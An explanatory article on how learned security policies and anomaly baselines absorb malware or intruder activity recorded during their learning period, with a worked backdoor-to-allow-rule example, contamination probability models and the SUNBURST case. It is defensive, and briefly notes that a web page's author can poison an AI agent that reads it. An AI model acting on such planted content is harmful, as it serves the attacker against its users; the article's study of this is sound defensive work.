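# When the learning period of a learned access policy is already compromised

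## What does a learning mode do, and what does it take for granted?

In learning mode, a security tool records what a program, a computer or a user does without blocking any of it, so that somebody can write a policy from the record. The recording time is called the learning period, and the resulting set of rules is a learned policy. When the learning period ends, the tool switches to enforcement, allowing whatever the rules cover and blocking or reporting the rest.

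A learning mode helps build an allow list, which blocks everything not on it, whereas a classic virus scanner blocks known bad files and lets everything else through. An allow list can therefore stop an attack nobody has seen before, provided the list is right. To write the list, someone must work out what each program legitimately needs, and a learning mode does this by recording what the programs do. This assumes that whatever the system did during recording is what it should do. If malware was running at the time, the tool records its behaviour too.

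At least four kinds of tools work this way. Program confinement tools, such as AppArmor, SELinux and TOMOYO in the Linux kernel, limit which files, network functions and privileges each program may use. Application allow-listing decides which programs may start. A web application firewall sits in front of a website and can learn which pages visitors normally request and which form fields and kinds of value they send. Cloud platforms can derive an account's permissions from logs of its past activity.

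### From record to rule

AppArmor's *Generate profiles with aa-genprof* walks through profiling ping, which tests whether another computer responds. The administrator begins with a test plan that lists everything the program does, including every command-line option. The tool then creates an empty profile for ping and puts it in "complain" mode, in which AppArmor logs violations of the profile but does not prevent them. (Explicit deny rules still apply in this mode, according to Ubuntu's *aa-complain* manual page.) Because the profile is empty, the log of violations amounts to a list of the privileges that ping uses. The administrator runs ping in a second window, then has the tool read the log and decides whether to allow, deny or ignore each event.

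In the walkthrough, the event is ping's request for the privilege to open raw network sockets. The administrator denies it and saves the profile, and ping stops working. The log establishes that ping requested the privilege, but the administrator has to decide whether ping should have it, and this tool adds no rule without that decision.

Other tools put the human decision later or make it easier to skip. *TOMOYO Linux* (Harada, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026), a translation of a 2012 paper, describes a learning mode that rejects nothing and automatically adds the missing permissions to the policy. The rules are at least narrow in one respect, because they attach to a program's execution history. A command shell opened at the console and one opened over a remote login can therefore have separate permissions, though both run the same file.

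SELinux decides whether to allow an operation by the labels, called types, on processes and files. Its companion tool audit2allow reads the log of refused operations and writes rules that would have allowed them. In ManKier's *audit2allow*, a program labeled myapp_t is refused when it tries to read a file labeled etc_t, and the tool writes one rule that lets the program open and read files of that type. The rule covers every file with that label, including those the program never touched. CentOS's *Minor Customizations of the Existing Policy* explains that several passes are usually necessary because each new rule lets the program continue only until its next refusal.

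The CentOS guide's longer example, for a customised logging service, shows what review involves. The tool produces eleven rules. Two of them would let the service create and delete files throughout a broad category of system directories, when it only needed a place for its logs. The remedy is to drop both rules and give the log directory its proper label. The trimmed list still grants the service sys_admin, a Linux privilege close to full administrator power, which the guide does not discuss.

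For Windows, Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* describes the same cycle for whole applications. A policy in audit mode logs each program that it would have refused, and a command converts those log entries into allow rules. The rules may identify a program by its publisher and file details or by a hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents. The administrator should then check that the new policy contains only applications the organisation wants. The command writes rules only for files still on the disk, so a program that ran once and deleted itself leaves a log entry but gets no automatic rule. This gives a little protection, probably unintentionally. In its planning guidance, Microsoft advises administrators to repeat the audit and adjustment until the remaining refusals are the ones they expect, and only then to enforce the policy, in stages.

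The learning period can take different forms. In Ivanti's *Understand the application control learn mode*, it can be a fixed span, after which the device returns to automatic blocking. In AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the administrator picks a range of past dates, and the service reads the activity log for those dates and drafts a policy template from the permissions the account used. AWS expects the administrator to add or remove permissions before attaching the policy to the account. The learning period here is a stretch of ordinary work that nobody set aside for learning and that may have included any kind of activity.

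### Why not write the policy by hand?

Writing an access policy by hand, instead of learning it, is hard because it requires detailed knowledge of the program. One example is containers, which are packaged applications that share the kernel of the computer they run on. A program asks the kernel for services through system calls, and an attacker inside a container can use any call the container has access to. Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025) note in *BEACON* that Docker, the best-known container system, leaves over 300 such calls open by default and blocks only 44. The database Redis uses different calls when it starts under a small supervising process, when it saves data to disk, and when large writes arrive in bulk. To tighten Docker's default by hand, an administrator would need to know all of these calls, which even Redis's developers might struggle to list from memory.

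In *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), a usability study of seccomp, the Linux mechanism that filters system calls, one participant dealt with the difficulty by having ChatGPT write the policy. The result permitted a call that starts other programs. The participant trusted it, though it was flawed and granted too much. This is a single case, but it makes plain that a hand-written policy is not the safe standard against which to judge a learned one. (The vendor grsecurity goes further and claims that learning usually yields a more secure policy than writing by hand.)

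A program can also derive the rules from source code or binaries without running them. Such static analysis includes every call the code might make, so it permits too much. Kang and colleagues tested policies from their own tool, which learns by running the container, against 45 known vulnerabilities. The policies protected 87% of containers on average, compared with 60% for static analysis. These are the developers' figures for their own tool, and they describe learning with nothing hostile in the container. Under those conditions, the case for learning from behaviour is strong.

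### A set of rules or a statistical model

Like tools that learn access policies, anomaly detectors learn from observed behaviour. An anomaly detector builds a statistical model of normal activity, its baseline, and reports departures from it. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US standards institute NIST, give the example of a network where web traffic averages 13% of bandwidth during working hours. The detector raises an alert when the share goes significantly above that. The training period that produces the baseline typically lasts days, sometimes weeks.

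The two kinds of learner react very differently to one bad event, as a hypothetical calculation with the 13% example shows. Suppose the baseline rests on 159 hourly readings with a mean of 13% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the alarm goes off three standard deviations above the mean, at 19%. During training, an intruder copies files out through the web for an hour and pushes that hour's reading to 33%. With 160 readings, the mean rises by (33 − 13)/160, to about 13.1%, and the standard deviation grows to about 2.5 points, which moves the alarm threshold to just under 21%. The detector is now a little less sensitive, but the alarm still goes off if the intruder does the same thing a week later.

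In its simplest form, a learned policy is the union of the rules produced by individual events. If event e produces rule r(e), the policy is r(e₁) ∪ r(e₂) ∪ … ∪ r(eₙ). A hostile event adds its full rule whether it happens once or a thousand times, so the same event raises no alarm when it happens again. More clean events don't help, because they add their own rules and don't remove the hostile one. In a detector that averages its readings, by contrast, more clean readings would slowly bring the alarm threshold back down.

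However, an administrator can read a list of rules and delete a bad one if they recognise it. A distorted threshold is harder to spot. Scarfone and Mell remark that analysts often cannot tell why a detector raised a particular alert, let alone why it failed to raise one.

This contrast is less sharp in real products. Kang and colleagues run each container under many configurations, keep the calls that turn up consistently, and let the operator weigh the rarer ones by how dangerous and how necessary they are. Such a policy might leave out a one-off hostile call, but it might also leave out a legitimate call that the program needs only when something goes wrong.

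### The clean-training assumption

Both kinds of learner rely on the clean-training assumption, which is that no attack or misuse takes place during the learning period. More precisely, let R be the set of events that the tool recorded, and W the set of events that the operator would want to permit if they knew everything about them. The assumption is that R is a subset of W. Contamination is any event in R that is outside W, whoever caused it and for whatever reason.

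Kang and colleagues state the assumption explicitly, which is unusual. They suppose that container images are not compromised when the operator downloads them, and conclude that no attacks occur while their tool is profiling. They justify this on the grounds that cloud providers scan images for vulnerabilities before deployment, but a scan for known vulnerabilities may miss a backdoor planted in an image. They also cite studies that found many public images, some with millions of downloads, contain critical flaws that stay unpatched for long periods. A vulnerable image is not necessarily compromised, though, and if profiling happens offline under workloads that the tool generates, an outsider has little chance to exploit the flaw during the recording. A tool that learns from a live system lacks this protection.

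People confuse this assumption with a second one, that the record is complete and everything the program legitimately needs has happened at least once. This second assumption often fails too. When Kang and colleagues varied start-up options across 15 popular container images, they found 11% more system calls than a default run had shown, and varying the workload gave 22% more. But an incomplete record causes visible failures. Redis, for example, stops with an error message, a user complains, and the administrator adds the rule. A contaminated record causes no such failures, because the hostile program runs as smoothly after enforcement as before, and a test that checks whether everything still works will pass.

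Scarfone and Mell mention a maintenance job that moves large files once a month, which a training period of a week or two may miss, so that the job later sets off a false alarm. Recording for longer and under more realistic conditions can make the record more complete, but every extra week on a live network is also another week in which something unwanted can get into it.

Scarfone and Mell pointed out in a 2007 NIST guide that a detector may observe malicious activity while it builds its first profile. They called the inadvertent inclusion of such activity a "common problem" with products of this kind, and added that administrators can sometimes edit it out of the profile if they know it is malicious. NIST published a draft revision of the guide in 2012 but retired it unfinished, so the 2007 text was never replaced.

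The assumption can fail in three ways, which call for different remedies. One is that an attacker or a piece of malware is on the system before the recording starts. The attacker doesn't need to know that a learning mode exists and only has to carry on as usual. Comodo's *HIPS Settings* addresses this case in a security suite for personal computers. In the suite's Training Mode, the software creates allow rules for every program that runs and shows no alerts, and Comodo advises users to be "100% sure" that all the applications on their computer are safe. Comodo's older *HIPS Behavior Settings* gives the same advice, and recommends another of the suite's modes for computers that are new or that the user knows to be clean. The advice is sound, but few home users can be that certain.

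The record can also be wrong without an intruder. Scarfone and Mell list authorised users who misuse their privileges among the causes of security incidents, along with people who mistype a computer's address and try to connect to the wrong machine. Similarly, if an administrator uses a powerful account for one emergency repair, a policy drawn from that month's logs will include the repair. Software can also request access it should not have. The CentOS guide gives the example of an application that asks to read and write the file where Linux keeps its list of user accounts. Because audit2allow would generate a rule to permit this, the guide cautions that a rule is not good or secure just because the tool produced it. In the audit2allow manual page, Manoj Srivastava and Dan Walsh also ask administrators to make sure that the operations they permit pose no security threat. Malware scanning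 will not catch these problems because no malware is involved, so someone who knows what the application is for has to review the rules.

Finally, an attacker may deliberately supply the activity that the system learns from, which is poisoning in the strict sense. Scarfone and Mell describe a version of this for detectors that keep adjusting their profile after the training period. The attacker starts with small amounts of malicious activity and increases them so slowly that the detector treats each increase as normal. Unlike malware that just happens to be present, this attacker has to know or guess that the system is learning. But they may not need to break in first, because sending the system input while it records can be enough. Any visitor can do this to a website whose firewall is in learning mode, and the author of a web page can do it to an AI agent that reads the page during a task.

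## How does an attack that runs during learning become a permission?

Suppose a small online shop runs its website on a Linux server. Some weeks ago, an attacker used a flaw in the product photo upload form to leave a backdoor script in the upload folder. The script runs whatever commands arrive in a specially formed web request. The owner, who hasn't noticed, decides to lock the server down with an allow list, so she switches on a learning mode for a week and carries on as normal.

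The web server program, apache2, runs under an account named www-data. Customers visit all week. The attacker calls the backdoor once, on Tuesday night. Among thousands of other events, the tool records these:

| What the web server did | Who or what caused it |
|---|---|
| read the shop's pages in /srv/shop | a customer browsing |
| created a picture in /srv/shop/uploads | the owner adding a product |
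| connected to the database at 10.0.0.5, port 3306 | a customer searching |
| started the command shell, /bin/sh | the backdoor |
| read /etc/backup/credentials, which holds the backup service's passwords | the backdoor |
| connected to 203.0.113.7, port 443 | the backdoor, sending the passwords out |

The log contains only the left column. It records the backdoor's actions under the web server's name because the backdoor's script runs inside the web server's process. Linux's ordinary file permissions didn't prevent the theft because the owner had left the password file readable to every account on the machine.

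The tool doesn't block the backdoor during the learning week, because it is only recording. Learning can also reduce the protection a server already had. According to the AppArmor manual, switching the whole system to complain mode disables all of AppArmor's protections, so a server that goes back into learning this way after a big software update is more exposed that week than the week before.

When the week ends, the tool turns the events into rules. In the notation of grsecurity, a set of security patches for the Linux kernel, the result would look roughly like this:

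```
role www-data u
subject /usr/sbin/apache2 o {
    /                         h
    /bin/sh                   rxi
    /etc/backup/credentials   r
    /srv/shop                 r
    /srv/shop/uploads         rwc
    -CAP_ALL
    bind disabled
    connect 10.0.0.5:3306 stream tcp
    connect 203.0.113.7:443 stream tcp
}
```

Saylor Academy's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, a course text that reproduces the grsecurity manual, explains the policy's structure. The "role" line names an account, the "subject" line names a program, and the lines inside the braces list what that program may use when that account runs it. The letters r, w, c and x stand for read, write, create and execute. The "h" on the first line inside the braces hides the entire file system, and the lines below it restore access to parts of it. The "i" makes the shell run under the web server's rules. The remaining lines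 remove all special privileges, forbid the program from listening on new network ports, and list the two addresses it may contact. A real policy would have many more lines, mostly for shared libraries.

The owner switches to enforcement. On the following Tuesday the attacker calls the backdoor again. It starts the shell, reads the password file and connects to 203.0.113.7. The kernel finds a rule that allows each action, including one that lets the web server start the shell, so it refuses none of them and therefore has nothing to log.

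Had the learning week been clean, the policy would not contain the shell, credentials and outside-address lines. The backdoor script would still have run, because the web server needs to read files in the upload folder, but its first attempt to start a shell would have failed and been logged. With those lines in the policy, the attempt leaves no such entry, which is how the tools are designed to work. The manual page for AppArmor's *aa-logprof*, which proposes policy changes based on logged events, describes the purpose of those changes as making sure that the same violation does not happen again.

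### Why the rules outlast the attack

The attacker had to call the backdoor only once, because generating a policy discards the repetition that makes up much of a learning log. In *Learning mode with grsecurity2/gradm2* (MichaelN and others, 2003), a thread on grsecurity's support forum, one user reports that a 41-megabyte log became a 33-kilobyte policy after almost seven hours of processing. Before generating a policy, another user removes the lines that came from updating the file-search index, which in his example shrinks the log from 3.5 megabytes to 650 kilobytes. A reviewer with the log could have noticed that the web server contacted the database thousands of times and started a shell once, but the policy gives both actions the same weight.

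The usual advice about how long to record makes this worse. *hardened-sources Role-based Access Control (RBAC)*, a 2016 post by a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, recommends recording for about a week, or at least for one full cycle of scheduled jobs. But malware often runs on a schedule too, so a recording long enough to include every nightly job will also include a backdoor that contacts its owner every night.

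The learner can then generalise the recorded event into a broader permission. According to grsecurity's *Quick-Start Guide*, users don't need to run the learning mode for weeks or try every program in every combination, because the tool analyses the recorded activity and allows for related use. If a program creates three temporary files with random names, a policy that allows only those three names will break the program the next day, so the learner has to allow a pattern or a folder.

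The same reasoning applies to files the backdoor created. Suppose it had written three randomly named files to a folder for temporary data. A rule for the whole folder would let it write any file there, including ones the attacker had not yet thought of. A wildcard can also match more than it appears to. According to the Saylor Academy text, an asterisk at the end of a path in grsecurity's notation matches everything below it, including subfolders, while an asterisk in the middle of a path stops at the next folder. Network rules can widen in a similar way. If the backdoor had contacted 203.0.113.7 one night and 203.0.113.9 the next, and a learner merged them into the range 203.0.113.0/24, the web server could contact 256 addresses, 254 of which the learner had never observed.

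How far a tool widens the access it observed depends on its heuristics, and sometimes it widens very little. In the Gentoo developer's example of a learned policy that is too strict, an administrator who logged in from one address during learning is refused when logging in from another. An attacker who changes servers could be refused in the same way.

grsecurity's heuristics also decide which programs need a compartment of their own. The *Quick-Start Guide* says that the learner marks a process as privileged if it uses root's special powers, accesses the internet or modifies important files, and separates it from the rest of the system. This makes sense for a mail server. But a backdoor that runs as a separate program and contacts an outside address meets the same criterion, so the learner would presumably give it its own block of rules, fitted to what it does.

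A learned rule also does not record who caused it. O'Reilly's *Restrict Applications with grsecurity* prints the rules that the tool learned for ifconfig, a small program for configuring network connections. They let it read or execute ten files and give it one privilege, for administering the network. Each line consists of a path and a few letters, with no date or count, and nothing about the user or input that led to it. This hardly matters for ifconfig, because a knowledgeable administrator can check ten files in a minute and would notice a password file among them. It matters more for a web server, which does many things on behalf of strangers. Many legitimate web applications start a shell, for example to run a program that resizes pictures. The line that lets the shop's web server start /bin/sh looks the same whether a picture tool or a backdoor put it there.

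Grsecurity keeps much better records of what it refuses than of what it learns to allow. The Gentoo post shows the log entry for one refusal, which includes the address of the remote login, the account, the program that made the attempt and the program that started it. An administrator can use these details to investigate a blocked action, but a rule in the policy comes with no such record. TOMOYO's rules preserve a little more because they are attached to a program's execution history. A reviewer who finds rules for a shell started by the web server might ask why the server needs one. But the history contains only programs, so it can't distinguish a customer's request from an attacker's if both pass through the same web server.

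The rules also remain after the malware is removed. Suppose that two months later the owner deletes the script and repairs the upload form. The policy is unchanged, so the web server may still start a shell, read the backup passwords and contact 203.0.113.7. In the summer, a different attacker gets in through a flaw in the shop's search page. This attacker has no use for the outside address unless a wider rule happens to cover a machine they control. The other two permissions are as useful to them as to the first attacker, and using them raises no alarm.

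To get rid of the rules, the owner would have to recognise and delete them, or learn again from a clean system with a new or empty log file. In *RBAC learning mode question* (mrspaghetti and others, 2012), another thread on the grsecurity forum, a user called peetaur explains that a new learning run adds to an existing log file instead of replacing it. If the owner cleaned her server but relearned into the old log, the rules from that Tuesday night would return.

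### What the policy still blocks

A contaminated policy is still an allow list, so it denies whatever nobody did during the learning period. The grsecurity forum post *learning nothing* shows a policy generated from an empty log. Its default role, which applies to every account without a role of its own, cannot see any files, has no special privileges and can neither make nor accept network connections. Any further access has to come from the log or from the tool's generalisations.

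So the shop's attacker can repeat what they did on Tuesday night but can't do much else. The backdoor can start a shell, but the shell runs under the web server's rules, which leave out most of the commands that make a shell useful. An attempt to read the owner's home directory, open a listening port or send data to a second server would fail and leave a log entry. If the attacker had planned to check on the backdoor that week and do the real work later, the policy would interrupt that work.

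*TOMOYO Linux Security Goal* (Handa, 2007) presented TOMOYO to the kernel developers' mailing lists. Serge Hallyn, a Linux kernel developer, replied that TOMOYO depends on a change of behaviour to detect intruders, because its policy comes mainly from the learning mode. He added that it should still stop and detect any intruder who tries something that the compromised software would not have done. Handa agreed with both points. In the shop, an intrusion that began before the learning period involves no change of behaviour until the attacker tries something new.

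The more an attacker did during the learning period, the less the policy helps. One visit that used three permissions leaves three bad rules, but an intruder who spent the week exploring the server, running tools and copying files would leave a policy that allows most of what an intruder wants to do. As a result, the most active attackers, who have the most to lose from a strict policy, end up with the loosest one.

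Two other limits apply to every policy of this kind, even a clean one. Attackers can still do harm within the permissions they have, as Handa acknowledged, and the passwords that the backdoor stole will work from any computer. An attacker who controls the kernel can also turn off enforcement. The Saylor Academy text describes this as common practice in kernel attacks and lists grsecurity among the systems exposed to it. If the malware already had that control when learning began, the policy would not restrain it.

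### Full-system learning in grsecurity

grsecurity's learning mode can cover every program and account on a machine at once, which makes it a good real case. (grsecurity is no longer freely available, as Gentoo's *Hardened/Grsecurity2 Quickstart* notes, but its documentation and old forum threads are still online.) The administrator controls it with a command called gradm. The Gentoo developer's post gives this order, with the comments reworded here:

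```
gradm -P              # set the main password
gradm -P admin        # set the password for the admin role
gradm -F -L /etc/grsec/learning.log      # start learning everywhere
                      # use the system for a week
gradm -F -L /etc/grsec/learning.log -O /etc/grsec/policy   # write rules
gradm -E              # start enforcing them
```

At the point where the week passes, the developer warns, "Don't do anything you don't want to learn." After enforcement begins, the administrator checks the log for refusals, switches to the admin role, edits the policy and reloads it.

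In the 2003 thread, Brad Spengler, grsecurity's maintainer, who posts as "spender", gives the steps in nearly the same order but turns the system off with gradm -D before writing the rules. Gentoo's *Quickstart* does this too and, more importantly here, writes the proposed rules to a separate file and has the administrator audit them before they become the policy. In the shorter version, the generated rules go directly into the live policy file. Only a refusal would then prompt the administrator to look at them again, and a rule that permits too much never causes one.

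If one program causes a cluster of refusals, the post suggests turning learning back on for that program alone and pasting the resulting block into the full policy. This is convenient, but each new learning period again relies on the machine being uncompromised, and by then the machine has been in use for longer and may have been compromised since the last one.

The warnings mostly concern the administrator's own work. The *Quick-Start Guide* tells users not to perform administrative tasks during learning, such as starting or stopping services, adding or removing users, or installing or removing software. It explains that users can no longer trust root, the all-powerful account on a Linux system. They should "assume root is the attacker" and do nothing they would not let an attacker do.

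In 2012 a forum user, mrspaghetti, had read that administrators should switch to the admin role for administrative tasks, and elsewhere that they should avoid such tasks altogether. He asked whether the commands he regularly ran as root in everyday use, sometimes only to read system messages, counted as administrative tasks. He had already been through the learning process once, and the resulting policy was so far off that he had to cut the power to regain control of his computer.

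Spengler replied that almost anything a user would do as root belongs under the admin role. Otherwise, he said, the system learns to allow actions that an attacker with uid 0 (the root account's user number) can then perform.

Suppose an administrator installs a software update as plain root during the learning week. The package manager, the program that installs software, replaces files in the system's program folders, and the learner adds rules that let root's package manager write there. A month later, an attacker takes over a service that runs as root and can now use the package manager to replace system programs with altered copies. The rules allow this even though nothing hostile happened during learning, because they apply to anyone who controls the root account.

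The admin role separates administrative work from ordinary root use. It has its own password and nearly unlimited permissions, so work done under it does not have to become a permission for ordinary root. In effect, this restores some of the human choice that learned rules lack. Spengler also suggested that in the future users could switch to a new role with any name during learning, and the learned policy would then contain a separate role for that kind of work.

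None of this advice helps if a program is already hostile. An administrator can postpone an update or switch roles, but she can't stop a backdoor she doesn't know about from running. Assuming that root is the attacker is a sensible way to decide what to do during the learning week, but it leaves out attackers who arrive before the policy is in force.

### An argument about TOMOYO in 2007

In the December 2007 discussion of TOMOYO on the kernel lists, Handa proposed recording what all applications do in a test environment and then holding them to that behaviour in production. He said that the learning mode would generate policies with "necessary and sufficient" permissions. He had in mind an attacker who later exploits a weakness in an application and makes it do something unexpected. He told Hallyn that users could run a system on the learned policy alone, basically without manual intervention,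 but he also said that administrators review the policy, so it needs to be readable.

In *Re: TOMOYO Linux Security Goal* (28 December 2007), Kletnieks objected that the learning mode won't produce rules for rarely run parts of a program, such as error handling, unless somebody finds a way to trigger them. He gave the example of a program that logs disk errors to a file. If no disk error happens during learning, the program gets no permission to write to that file, and when an error does occur, the administrator won't know what it was. Another developer, Pavel Machek, pointed out that a missing permission can even create a security hole. Administrators create the file /etc/nologin to keep ordinary users from logging in, and a login program that isn't allowed to see it could let them in anyway. An incomplete record therefore usually causes visible failures, but there are exceptions.

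Handa replied on 30 December that the learning mode only automates adding permissions and that the correct policy depends on the user. Some people would accept unneeded permissions to avoid breaking something rare, and others would rather risk the breakage than grant them. TOMOYO has a permissive mode for checking a policy before enforcing it, and anyone who enforces a wrong policy without confirming that it suits the system is at fault.

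This is partly right, because a tool that records behaviour can't determine which behaviour its owner wants, so somebody has to decide. But checking the policy in permissive mode would not have helped the shop's owner, because the rules already allowed the backdoor's actions. She would have had to read the rules and know that her shop software never starts a shell. Handa had described TOMOYO as a tool for average users and administrators, many of whom would not know that.

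Kletnieks replied the same day and rejected the idea that correctness is a matter of preference. He wrote that a correct policy allows the events that should happen and rejects those that should not, regardless of how it was created. Handa's two kinds of user differ only in which errors harm them more. Kletnieks had no objection to a learning mode that writes 95% of a policy, provided users know they must test or verify the rest. He suggested, for example, analysing the program's source code to find where it should create files, and adding any folders the learned policy lacks.

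He then described the opposite error, in which the learned policy includes folders that the tool should not have learned. In that case, he wrote, "you've got a *bigger* problem." He added that he had worked on more than one case in which the baseline measurement of a system happened to include an actual intrusion. Handa had not considered this possibility in earlier replies. The account is first-hand, but it is one practitioner's recollection, and he gave no dates, numbers or details of the systems.

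## How likely is it that a system is compromised while it learns?

Kletnieks had seen intrusions inside baselines more than once, but he did not say how often it happens. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let p be the probability that malware or an intruder is already on a machine when the learning period begins, r the daily rate of new compromise, and T the length of the learning period in days. The record stays clean if the machine starts clean, which has probability 1 − p, and nothing gets in during the T days. If intrusions arrive at random at a constant rate, the probability that none arrives is e^(−rT). The chance of contamination on one machine is therefore

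c = 1 − (1 − p)e^(−rT)

As an illustration, suppose p = 0.5%, r = 0.01% a day and T = 14 days. Then c = 1 − 0.995 × e^(−0.0014), or about 0.64%. Compromises that predate the recording account for 0.5 points of that, and the two weeks of learning add only about 0.14 points.

An administrator with many similar machines may merge their recordings into one policy. The merged policy contains every rule that any machine produced, so one contaminated machine is enough to spoil it. For n independent machines, the chance is

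C = 1 − (1 − c)^n

With 200 machines, this comes to about 72%. The expected number of contaminated machines is only 1.3, but a rule learned from one of them becomes a permission on all 200. (The formula also works for recordings of AI agents, with n counting runs, though the chance per run may be quite different.)

The model treats every compromise as contamination, which overstates the risk a little, because malware that does nothing during the recording adds no rules to the policy. But the model leaves out misuse by authorised users and careless work by administrators.

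### When the machines are not independent

Suppose all 200 machines are copies of one disk image, and the 0.5% is the chance that this image is infected. Then either every machine starts out compromised or none does, and only the later intrusions are independent. The chance that the merged policy is contaminated falls to 1 − 0.995 × e^(−200 × 0.0014), or about 25%. But if the image is infected, the same hostile events appear in all 200 records, so an administrator can't detect them by comparing machines.

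Compromises of machines on the same network are not independent either, because intruders move between them. In *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases, the security company Sophos found that attackers took a median of 3.4 hours after getting in to go after Active Directory, the Windows service that manages accounts across an organisation. An intruder who controls that service can reach most of the other machines.

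### What can published figures replace?

Incident-response firms only see organisations that have had an incident, so we can't estimate p or r for the average machine from their reports. The firms do publish dwell time, the time an intruder is present before being detected, which links p and r. If intrusions arrive at rate r and last D days on average, the share of machines that are compromised at any moment settles at p = rD/(1 + rD), which is close to rD when rD is small. The chance that a machine's learning period is contaminated is then roughly r(D + T). The learning period effectively starts D days early, because an intruder who got in during those days is probably still there. The illustrative figures above imply a dwell time of about 50 days.

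Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a global median dwell time of 14 days for the 2025 investigations by this Google-owned incident-response firm, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Cases involving a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days. Sophos reports a median of three days. The table treats each of these figures as an average in the model, keeping r at an assumed 0.01% a day and T at 14.

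| Dwell time used for D | Compromised at the start (p) | One machine contaminated | 200 merged machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (Sophos, median) | 0.03% | 0.17% | 29% |
| 14 days (Mandiant, median) | 0.14% | 0.28% | 43% |
| 122 days (Mandiant, median for espionage) | 1.2% | 1.3% | 93% |
| 393 days (Mandiant, BRICKSTORM average) | 3.8% | 3.9% | over 99.9% |

If the dwell time is three days, most of the contamination arrives during the learning period, so a shorter period helps. If it is 122 days, about nine-tenths of the contamination is already there when learning starts, so checking the machine first matters far more than the length of the learning period.

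The two medians differ so much partly because the firms have different customers. Sophos drew 84% of its cases from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% from customers whose systems it was already monitoring. The median was two days among those monitored customers, compared with five for organisations that called in Sophos's incident-response team. Mandiant counts only investigations of targeted attacks. The small shop from the previous section had nobody monitoring its server, so the two-day figure would be too low for it.

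Both medians are probably too low for this purpose. Investigators have to reconstruct the date of entry from evidence that is often incomplete, and if the earliest traces are gone, the intrusion looks shorter than it was. Mandiant warns that the usual 90 days of log retention is too short to show how the longest intrusions began, and Sophos found firewalls that kept their logs for seven days or even 24 hours. Intrusions that nobody detects never enter the statistics. Many of those that do are revealed by attackers who want to be paid. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, whereas a backdoor that quietly copies files gives no such notice.

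A median also barely reflects the long intrusions, which matter most here. In a made-up example, nine of ten intrusions last three days and one lasts 393 days. The median is three days, but the mean is 42. The long intrusion accounts for 393 of the 420 compromised days, so if a learning period begins while one of the ten is under way, there is a 94% chance that it is the long one. With D at 42 days, p is 0.42%, close to the 0.5% in the first example. Mandiant's figures show the same mixture of many short intrusions and a few very long ones.

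### How long do products learn?

Gentoo advised a learning period of about a week for grsecurity, and the NIST guide mentioned days or sometimes weeks. Newer products let the customer choose the length or measure it in something other than days. In one anomaly-detection feature described by Trend Micro, the administrator chooses the learning time, and the software then switches automatically to detecting or enforcing. Learning time accumulates only while the device is on. If the feature counts hours, a 14-day period takes six calendar weeks on a computer that is on for eight hours a day.

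According to *Detections* by StepSecurity, a company that protects automated software builds, when its product watches an access token (a key that lets a program act for a user), it treats every country from which the token is used in its first seven days as normal. Customers can set this period anywhere from one to 30 days. The product learns the token's normal rate of activity from its first 24 hours of actual use, a period adjustable from one to 168 hours.

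According to StepSecurity's *Baseline*, a build job's baseline of network connections is considered stable by default once the job has completed 100 runs without a change to it. Customers can choose a number of days instead. If no new connections appear, a job that runs ten times a day reaches that point in ten days, while a weekly job needs almost two years. On Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, StepSecurity requires only 40 unchanged runs.

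A stable baseline can still be contaminated, because a backdoor that contacts the same address on every run adds nothing new after the first.

The table below shows the trade-off, again with p = 0.5% and r = 0.01% a day. Its second column gives the chance, e^(−T/30), of missing a legitimate event that occurs at random about once every 30 days, such as an unusual repair job.

| Learning period | Rare legitimate event missed | One machine contaminated | 200 merged machines |
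|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 0.51% | 64% |
| 7 days | 79% | 0.57% | 68% |
| 14 days | 63% | 0.64% | 72% |
| 30 days | 37% | 0.80% | 80% |
| 90 days | 5% | 1.39% | 94% |

For a single machine, extending the recording from 14 to 90 days cuts the chance of missing the event from 63% to 5% and adds three-quarters of a percentage point of contamination. That seems worthwhile, but the two errors aren't equally harmful, because people usually notice a missing rule much sooner than a bad one.

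Merging recordings from many machines looks riskier than recording one machine for longer. Recording 200 machines for one day and recording one machine for 200 days both give 200 machine-days of behaviour, but the first has a 64% chance of contamination and the second about 2.5%, because each extra machine may already have been infected at the start. However, a recording of one machine misses behaviour that occurs only on others, so an administrator whose machines do different work may still have to merge recordings or keep separate policies.

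### Software that arrives infected

In a supply-chain compromise, attackers alter a product before its customers receive it. Installing only official software on a fresh machine doesn't keep the malware out, and every customer who records the product's behaviour also records the behaviour of the same malware.

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) revealed that attackers had put a backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, into Orion's updates. The infected updates carried SolarWinds' digital signature, dated between March and May 2020, and were available on its website. More than 18,000 customers downloaded them, according to Global Security Mag's *Kaspersky shares initial analysis into the Sunburst malware*.

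FireEye's analysis of the code shows that the backdoor compared its file's date with the current time and ran only if the file was at least 12 to 14 days old, with the exact threshold chosen at random. iTnews' *Microsoft details "incredible effort" to hide by SolarWinds hackers* and ExtraHop's *Taxonomy of SUNBURST DNS Abuse Tactics* both give a delay of at least two weeks, but FireEye's figure is probably more exact because it comes with the details of the check. ExtraHop points out that the delay kept the backdoor hidden while customers tested the update before deploying it.

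Because of this delay, a company that installed the update and began recording Orion on the same day would have recorded only legitimate behaviour after seven days, even though the backdoor was on the machine throughout. If the learned policy listed the internet addresses that Orion may contact, it would block and log the backdoor's first attempt to reach its operators a week later. A 30-day recording would include that contact, so the policy would permit it. The shorter period is safer in this case, but only for a company that started recording straight away. ExtraHop estimates that the attackers were inside their victims' networks for six to eight months before the news became public, and a company that began recording in the middle of that time could have recorded the backdoor's activity on any day.

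The hostile events would not have stood out in the record. The backdoor ran inside Orion's normal process, disguised its traffic as the program's usual reporting to SolarWinds, and stored its data in one of Orion's own configuration files. The one clear oddity was that it looked up generated names ending in avsvmcloud.com, a domain with no connection to SolarWinds. Because the names varied, a policy listing exact names would probably have blocked new ones, but a learner that generalised to the whole domain would have allowed them all.

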